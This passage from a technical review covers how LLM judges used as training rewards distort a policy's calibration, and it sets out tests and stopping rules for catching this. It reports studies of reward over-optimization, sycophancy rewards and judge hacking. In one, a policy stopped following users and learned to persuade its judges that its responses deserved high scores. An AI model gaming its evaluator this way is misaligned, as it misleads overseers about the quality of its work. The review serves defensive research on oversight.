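| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.839 |

The retrained reward model produced a better-calibrated policy on all six tests. With the original reward model, the policy seems to have reported full confidence almost every time. Its accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test, and they would add up to exactly 1 if it always reported full confidence. Its confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The first calculation predicts this result if the bonus for confidence is large enough.

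This is the best evidence here that a reward model's treatment of confidence affects the policy's calibration. We can't tell from it how much of the original overconfidence came from bias, because the retraining both removed a preference and taught the reward model to penalize confidence in poor responses. That penalty could improve calibration even if the original reward model had been neutral.

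The results also depend on the prompts. When Leng and colleagues used the original reward model but didn't ask for confidence during training, ECE was lower after PPO than before it on four of the six tests. The reward model may have had little effect on confidence scores because the policy wasn't writing them during training. These are also 2024 models, and the newer reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used did not raise confidence unless they added a length penalty.

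### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

In an April 2026 study, Sahoo tested whether sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, causes the same kind of damage. Each training prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. The model received 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing, and received 0.2 for a noncommittal reply. Words such as "definitely" could add as much as half a point. A program computed the score by searching for keywords, without a judge model.

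Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions after 750 steps of GRPO. A control model had instead learned to imitate correct answers to the trivia questions.

| Model | ECE | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

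The sycophancy-trained model had the highest ECE, but it was not significantly higher than the untrained model's (*p* = 0.38) or the control's (*p* = 0.41). If training had no effect on calibration, differences at least this large would still occur about 40% of the time. The results therefore don't show the "calibration collapse" mentioned in the paper's title.

These results don't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless, either. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have been too weak. Beforehand, the model corrected the user in two of the three prompts Sahoo inspected, so it seldom produced the agreement that the reward was meant to reinforce. Sahoo also measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, rather than the confident words that the bonus rewarded.

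Sahoo suggests adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. This penalty is the improper score from the first section, so it could make overconfidence worse.

### When training selects for the judge's mistakes

All three calculations use fixed biases, but a judge's errors can grow during training because the policy starts to write different text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimization* as the stage at which a higher score from the judge means lower true quality. Over-optimization is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

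Even an accurate judge can fail in this way. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks, however bad the rest is. A developer who checks 1,000 responses by hand has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase, and would then rightly conclude that the judge is accurate on ordinary text. But training samples far more responses, and any response containing the phrase scores higher than most of its group.

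If the odds of the phrase double every 20 updates, it appears in 0.3% of responses after 100 updates, 9% after 200 and 77% after 300. The judge hasn't changed, but by then it can't judge most of the text it reads. If the judge grades changes of belief, the phrase might make any new probability sound carefully reasoned.

The standard way to study this is to use a strong "gold" model in place of human judgment. Researchers use the gold model to label training data for a weaker model, train a policy on the weaker model's scores, and then score the policy with the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the method and found that the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not over-optimize more, though the paper notes that other internal results contradicted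 this.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows it, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small policies for up to 1,200 steps, using the trained judges'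 scores as the reward.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up over-optimized. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, nor did grading criteria written by the gold judge.

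Policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge only if their judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. This table compares some of the judges. Agreement, where 100 is perfect, was measured on fixed text before the policies were trained.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
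| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it ended with high gold scores. Agreement on fixed text was therefore a poor predictor of how a judge would perform in training.

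The high gold scores were also misleading. When the researchers read 100 responses from one of the most successful policies, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to persuade judges that its responses were appropriate and deserved high scores. The gold judge still gave such responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the pattern. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

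A likely explanation is that judges trained to reason like the gold judge shared its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to deceive one could deceive the other. A second judge is a poor check if it can make the same mistakes. The scores also gave little early warning, because they rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, much like the phrase in our illustration.

Over-optimization doesn't always happen, at least in short runs. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge's scores with the answer key on all 25,600 responses from their main training run. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy wasn't learning to exploit the judge. A second judge, built on the same language model, scored 0.09 to 0.13 too low but was equally stable.

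In a separate run on hard problems, their judge's scores were too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. But the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed the same throughout the 50 steps, which suggests that the judge was overconfident about hard problems and the policy had not learned to fool it. These runs were much shorter than Liu, Yu and colleagues', and deciding whether a mathematical answer is right leaves less room for persuasion than grading responses to general requests.

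### Which links have evidence from training

Changing the reward can change the confidence a policy expresses. Tan and colleagues showed this experimentally by changing the scoring rule, Leng and colleagues by retraining the reward model, and Lamparth and colleagues by adding a length penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to deceive a judge that looked accurate on fixed text, but they did not measure calibration.

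It is still an inference that training with a language model judge biased against hedges produces an overconfident policy. The tests in the last section show that some judges have this bias, and the calculations show that it would reward overconfidence, but none of these experiments compared a policy trained with a biased judge to one trained with the bias removed. The effect of wrong verdicts on stated confidence is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, because it follows directly from the scoring rule if training comes close to the optimum.

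The evidence is weakest for changes of belief. A judge that rewards apparent second thoughts should teach a policy to revise its beliefs without a reason, but that prediction comes from a fixed test with pairs of separate responses. It is also unclear whether over-optimization would make a policy overconfident, since the text a judge scores highest could just as well sound humble.

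## Testing the judge before and during training

No published experiment lets a developer predict how much a particular judge will distort a policy's confidence, so developers have to test the judge they plan to use. It makes sense to start with tests that take little compute and need no training, because a judge that fails them needs a new prompt or a replacement anyway.

### Pairs that differ only in a confidence phrase

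The developer takes a few hundred responses from the policy and makes a second version of each that differs only in a word or phrase such as "probably". The judge scores both versions. If the judge is only meant to decide whether the answer is right, it should give both the same score.

Suppose the judge scores 200 pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hedged version scores 0.12 lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 / √200 = 0.028, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about −0.18 to −0.06. This excludes zero, so the judge penalizes hedging.

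In the last section, a deduction of 0.09 was enough to remove a policy's reason to state an honest 60% instead of 90%. This judge's average penalty is larger than that if its score enters the reward at full weight. Smaller biases take more pairs to detect. With the same standard deviation, it would take about 1,500 pairs to distinguish an average difference of 0.02 from zero.

A judge that grades confidence needs a different test, because a hedge should sometimes change its score. The developer can show it hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. The judge should prefer the hedged version when the evidence is plainly inconclusive and the unhedged version when the evidence settles the question. To test how the judge grades changes of belief, the developer can give it two versions with the same evidence and probabilities, adding "on reflection" to one. A higher score for that version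 is a sign that the judge has failed.

Choosing the phrases takes some care, because a judge can have good reasons to mark down "I don't know", as we saw with the inserted phrases that amounted to refusals. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a more careful word list. It includes hedges such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and confident words such as "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". Its matching program skips a word if "not", "never" or a similar word appears within the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. The list leaves out common phrases such as "I think", which the developer would have to add.

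It also helps to include control pairs where the added phrase is unrelated to confidence, such as "in this case". If these phrases also lower the score, the judge is reacting to the extra words or the edit, not to the expressed doubt.

Matched pairs reveal only the biases that the developer thought to test. An average near zero can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. For example, the judge might penalize hedges in medical answers and reward them in legal ones, so the developer should check the average for each subject.

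### Agreement with experts on hedged and confident text

The next test compares the judge with subject experts. A single agreement rate can hide poor agreement on hedged responses, because most responses contain no hedge. Suppose the judge agrees with experts on 180 of 200 plain responses and 35 of 50 hedged ones. Its overall agreement is 86%, but it is 90% on plain responses and only 70% on hedged ones. With only 50 hedged responses, the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from about 7 to 33 points, so it is better to collect equal numbers of plain and hedged responses.

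The developer should also count how often the judge scored higher than the experts and how often it scored lower. If the judge scored lower in 13 of the 15 disagreements on hedged text, it is probably biased against hedging. If the errors are evenly split, hedged answers may be harder to grade, perhaps because policies hedge on difficult questions.

A developer who revises the judge's prompt after this test needs new examples for the next one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), tuning a judge on ten cases fitted it to those cases rather than to human judgment in general. Six rounds of prompt revisions, checked against 54 code repositories that experts had labelled, failed to fix the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) adds that a revision can correct known errors but cause new ones on cases the judge used to handle well. It also defines *judge drift*, in which an unchanged judge loses agreement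 with people because the cases have changed. Training a policy deliberately changes the cases the judge scores, so good agreement before training may not last.

Experts can have the same bias as the judge. If they mark down hedged answers because they find them annoying, their grades will match the judge's and the test will miss the bias. For questions with known answers, the developer can also check the experts' grades against those answers.

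### Comparing the spread with the judge's noise

Expert time is expensive, and nobody can repeat an expert review after every small change to a prompt. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use a cheaper test to reject bad candidates before experts see them. Their report, *Thomson*, describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, partly by reinforcement learning with judges.

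The test checks whether the judge can distinguish between responses to the same prompt, or whether their scores differ mostly because of judge noise. To measure the noise, the developer has the judge score the same responses several times with the same settings. This table shows invented scores for three responses to one prompt.

| Response | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
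| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The calculation takes three steps:

1. The two scores for each response are 0.10 apart, which gives a variance of 0.10² / 2 = 0.005. Averaged over the responses, this is the judge's noise.
2. Training scores each response only once. If we pick one of the two scores for each response at random, the variance across the three responses is 0.0425 on average. This is the spread that the policy would learn from.
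3. The spread contains both real differences and noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) therefore comes from SNR² = spread / noise − 1 = 0.0425 / 0.005 − 1 = 7.5, so the ratio is about 2.7.

Using the averages in the last column instead of single scores would make the judge look better than it is, because averaging removes noise that would be present in training. A real test needs many prompts, since an estimate from three responses is very unreliable.

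A ratio of 1 means that real differences and noise are equally large. If the ratio is near 0, almost everything the policy would learn from is noise, and the developer should change the judge. Chen, Parker and colleagues ran this test when they changed the judge model, its prompt, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria per call. The ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, but they call it an imperfect diagnostic and used it only to reject judges. A rising reward also doesn't prove that the policy has improved.

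A biased judge can pass this test. Suppose a judge can't tell good responses from bad ones but always deducts 0.12 for a hedge, and half the responses contain one. The deduction alone adds 0.0036 to the variance. With the same noise as above, the SNR is √(0.0036 / 0.005) = 0.85, and a harsher deduction would raise it further. The test can't distinguish a consistent preference for good answers from a consistent preference for confident ones, so it can't replace the matched pairs.

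A judge can also be perfectly repeatable because it gives every response the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted ties between responses to the same question. Judges graded medical and scientific answers either by marking each criterion true or false or by rating it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings.

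Their results also give a reason not to choose a judge by accuracy alone. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but the policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Many of these differences were small, and a stronger language model assigned the final scores, so we can't be sure that the policies were better. Still, the developer should measure how often the judge gives tied scores as well as how accurate it is, because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score.

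### Correcting the judge's probabilities

Some judges replace the verdict with a probability that the answer is right. That probability is usually miscalibrated, but a developer can correct much of the error, as Agnihotri and Kapoor do in two steps.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge chooses between the options "correct" and "incorrect". To cancel position bias, they ask each question with the options in both orders and average the two probabilities. If "correct" gets 80% when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, the result is 75%. The averaging matters a lot for some judges. Without it, a conventional judge they built for comparison lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one test and 8.8 on another.

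They then apply *Platt scaling*, a formula that stretches and shifts the probabilities:

log-odds of the corrected probability = *a* × log-odds of the original + *b*

*a* moves all probabilities towards or away from 50%, and *b* raises or lowers them. The developer chooses the values that best fit a set of answers known to be right or wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 answers that four other models had given to mathematics problems, then kept *a* and *b* fixed during training. We can use their published values to see what the correction does.

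| Original probability | Corrected, their judge (*a* = 1.04, *b* = −0.56) | Corrected, conventional judge (*a* = 0.72, *b* = −0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 31% |
| 75% | 64% | 50% |
| 95% | 92% | 79% |

Both judges had been too generous, and the conventional one much more so at the top of the scale.

About a hundred labelled examples are enough to fit the correction well, but they need to resemble the text that the judge will score in training. The correction fitted to mathematics lowered the ECE of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge in four other subjects, but raised the conventional judge's ECE in all four. The same correction left Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge overconfident about computer code. Only 74% of the programs that the judge had originally given more than a 90% chance of being right were right. Refitting the correction on 100 code examples reduced the judge's ECE on code from 0.142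 to 0.090.

Platt scaling with a positive *a* can't remove a bias against hedges, because it doesn't change the order of the judge's scores. If a hedged right answer scored below a confident wrong one before the correction, it still does afterwards. The developer could fit *a* and *b* separately for hedged and plain text to correct the average bias, but this would require more labels.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards in training

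Few researchers have measured whether a judge stays calibrated while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, in which Agnihotri and Kapoor present these corrections, measures this on every response the policy wrote during training.

Their judge is a *decision model*. They started from a 27-billion-parameter language model and added a trained component that reads the model's internal state and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. The conventional judge uses the same underlying model, prompt and corrections, and neither judge sees the reference answer. The conventional judge takes its probabilities from how likely the model is to write each option's letter next, so any difference between the two comes from how they read the probabilities.

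The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on math problems for 100 steps. Its reward was the judge's corrected probability that the answer was right. A program also recorded whether each answer matched the key, but this did not affect the reward. The table shows the trained policy's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, and how well calibrated each judge was on the policy's 25,600 answers.

| Source of the reward | Policy's accuracy | Judge's ECE | Judge's Brier score |
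|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Coin flips | 72.8% | | |
| Conventional judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

The decision model had about half the calibration error of the conventional judge, although both had been fitted to other models' answers. This is good evidence that a correction made before training can remain effective for at least 100 training steps.

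The judge's better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the conventional judge scored 1.3 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.5 to 3.1) includes zero. Part of the reason is that scoring every answer too low by the same amount worsens a judge's ECE but doesn't change the advantages. Agnihotri and Kapoor also note that a judge's ability to rank answers helps only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and most groups contained only one kind.

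Calibration failed in the separate run on hard problems, where the judge's average score was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were right. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1% in that run, compared with 75.3% when training on the answer key, but this gap could be due to chance. The judge was slightly underconfident on the full set of problems, so a developer who checked only the overall average could miss errors that go in opposite directions on easy and hard questions.

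These experiments reward correctness rather than expressed uncertainty, so they don't show whether the policy's own calibration improved. The judge's calibration would matter more if training rewarded the policy for matching the judge's probability, because the policy would then learn the judge's overconfidence on hard problems.

Besides the limits already mentioned (the authors' company built the judge, and the policy has only 1.7 billion parameters), each reward had only one training run, and the judge was many times larger than the policy.

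### Logging true outcomes without rewarding them

The most useful idea from that experiment is the record of true outcomes. Developers who use a judge lack an answer key for most of their prompts, but they can mix in some questions that have one. The judge scores these like any others. A program also checks the answers, computes the Brier score of the policy's stated confidence, and logs it without counting it toward the reward. To test how the policy updates its beliefs, developers could use games with an exact posterior, such as the cup game.

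The judge's own score can't distinguish real progress from gains that exploit the judge's bias. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because an automatic optimizer had found phrases that the judge rated highly.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using judges that could not see the answers. Before training, he fitted two parameters to each judge's scores, much as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. The table shows some of the results on 200 held-out problems.

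| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepts, before and after 150 steps | Right answers, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| None (answer key) | 1.5B | | 61% → 65% |

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. Training on the answer key did help the larger policy, by 5.4 points on a test of 500 problems, so the flat accuracy in its judge-trained runs came from the judge's reward. (The smaller policy gained nothing clear from the answer key either.)

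Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added the numbers and got a total of 31. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a score of 0.82.

Judge size may explain why this happened so quickly in Wang's study when Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of it in 100 steps. Their judge was much larger than any of Wang's, and in his results, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less fooled. But the two studies also used different training settings, and Wang's divided the advantages by the standard deviation.

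His experiment also shows that it matters which answers the developer logs. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the answers that the policies wrote during training became more accurate at first. In the four cases he examined, this was mostly because the policies had become less random and gave their usual answer more often. That usual answer was right about as often as before. A developer who logged only training answers could have mistaken this for learning. It is safer to also test the policy at regular intervals on questions outside the training set, always taking its most likely answer.

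It takes a large test to detect a small difference in accuracy. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a 2-point fall would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

A log of checkable questions doesn't show how the policy and the judge behave on questions without an answer key. The policy may learn to report its confidence accurately in arithmetic but still overstate it in history, and the judge may be more likely to reward overstated confidence when a question has no answer key. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing checkable questions that resemble the others in subject, length and style.

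### Comparing a judge from another model family

A second judge can score the responses that no program can check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training with written grading criteria, has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. A widening gap between their scores is the sign of failure. The size of the gap at any one time means little, because a second judge that is always 0.1 stricter produces a gap of 0.1 from the start. A gap that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge.

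Changing the judge can reverse a result. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on speaking agents that reason continuously, first found an advantage for its method using a judge related to its training. An independent judge reversed the advantage for all seven models, and the two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.07. Much of the original advantage disappeared when the first judge saw only the words a user would hear, without the model's reasoning. Developers of a calibration reward can run the same check by hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge and seeing whether the scores change.

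Agreement between two judges is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5, which matches their estimate. Adding more judges with the same correlation soon helps very little, because the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges, and that the best single judge did better than the panel.

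Choosing more accurate judges doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer, or share an architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found the strongest correlations among accurate frontier models, even those from different companies.

The most serious error these checks can miss is therefore one that every judge shares. Suppose all the available judges treat a disputed medical claim as settled. A policy that states the claim with certainty will get high scores from the training judge, the second judge and any panel, so the scores will never diverge. In the gold-judge experiment described earlier, policies learned to fool the stronger judge as well as the one that trained them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which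 mistakes the judges share. For calibration, these should include questions on which experts are truly uncertain, because shared false certainty would do the most damage there.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A strong judge may be too expensive to score every response, but the developer can use it when a cheaper judge's score is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using a reward model that compares two responses to the same prompt. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,800 pairs that people had ranked.

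The reward model also estimates how much a pair of responses differs from the pairs it was trained on. If the estimate is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the responses instead. The estimate is meant to exclude uncertainty caused by the two responses being about equally good, since a stronger judge may not compare them any better.

The table shows the results on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also sent R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random.

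| Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, presumably because they were harder, but in about 540 seconds accuracy still reached 90.6% with them, compared with 89.1% with random pairs. Sending 42.5% of the pairs to R1 achieved most of the gain from sending them all, in a little over half the time. On RM-Bench, a harder test, sending 44.1% of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs and 88.1% for R1 alone.

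The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a policy with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a strong model compares its responses with another model's. The policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs during training, and 28.5% when it judged about as many random pairs. They didn't measure how confident the policies sounded.

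This method depends on the weaker judge being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and we saw earlier that judges often aren't. A linear probe can estimate a judge's uncertainty, and Radharapu and colleagues found that it took about a tenth of the computing needed to estimate it by sampling ten verdicts. But if the policy finds a phrase that makes the weaker judge both wrong and certain, neither the probe nor sampling will send the case to the stronger judge. The developer should therefore also send the stronger judge a small random share of the cases that the weaker one is sure about. If the stronger judge overturns a growing share of these verdicts as training continues, the policy is probably exploiting the weaker judge.

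The stronger judge may make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models, the kind of judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor use, with ordinary language model judges. The ordinary judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning. Routing cases between the two kinds of judge brought only small gains.

### What should stop a run

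The developer should write down the stopping rules before training starts, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result when the judge's score is still rising. These signs are serious enough to stop a run:

- The judge's score rises while the Brier score on the checkable questions gets worse.
- The policy's average stated confidence rises clearly more than its accuracy does, unless it was underconfident to begin with.
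- The scores of the training judge and the judge from another family keep moving apart.
- The judge accepts a much larger share of wrong answers than it did before training.

Wang measures the last sign with the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible increase. If the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and accepts 44% now, the fooled fraction is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.30. In his experiments, it reached 0.3 after about 13 to 49 steps, depending on the judge and the policy. He used it to measure when judges began to fail rather than to decide when to stop training, so 0.3 is only a reasonable starting point for a stopping rule.

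A single bad reading isn't enough evidence of a problem, because a check repeated often will sometimes fail by chance. If a check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the developer runs it 20 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring two bad readings in a row, as Wang does, cuts that chance to about 5% if the readings are independent.

Some changes that look suspicious are harmless. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the policy's answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, but they also grew to 1,049 tokens in the run trained on the answer key. The policy had therefore probably learned that longer reasoning helps, rather than that the judge prefers longer answers. An increase in length is a reason to look more closely, but is not enough on its own to justify stopping training.

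Stopping training early can be better than continuing with more restrictions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting model did better than both a model trained to the end and one trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they could contain judge errors too.

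After stopping training, the developer can return to the last version of the policy that passed every check. People can label the responses that the judge scored wrongly, and the developer can use those labels to correct the judge or choose a new one. Restarting with the same judge would probably lead the policy to the same weakness.

### Measuring calibration after training

The final test should not involve the training judge. Agent-BRACE's test did, which made its results hard to interpret. The cleanest test uses questions with known outcomes, such as questions about events that happened after the policy's training data ended. The policy states an answer and a probability, and a program computes the Brier score and the ECE. If the answers must be matched to a reference, people or a different judge can do it.

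The developer should give the same questions to the policy from before training for comparison, because a small test makes the ECE look too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated policy answers 200 questions, which fall evenly into ten groups. In a group of 20 answers with a stated confidence of 70%, the share of right answers will differ from 70% by about 8 points on average, by chance. The ECE will therefore be around 0.08 instead of zero. With 2,000 questions, it would be closer to 0.03.

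Accuracy and the number of questions the policy refuses to answer are also worth checking, since a policy can improve its calibration by no longer trying to answer correctly. For a policy that takes actions, the developer can count how often it gives a final answer while its stated belief still includes several possibilities, as Sin and colleagues did.

If the policy expresses confidence in ordinary prose, no program can convert its words into a probability without some error. A developer can instead show people the answers, ask which ones they would accept, and compare their decisions with the truth. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with five people. A larger one would show whether training with the judge had made the policy express confidence in a way that people understand.

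None of these tests covers the questions that made a judge necessary. Good calibration on resolved forecasts is some reason to trust a policy's confidence about events that haven't happened yet, but a much weaker reason to trust its confidence in a moral argument or a historical interpretation. For those, the developer can rely only on people's judgments and other models' scores, which may all be wrong in the same direction.
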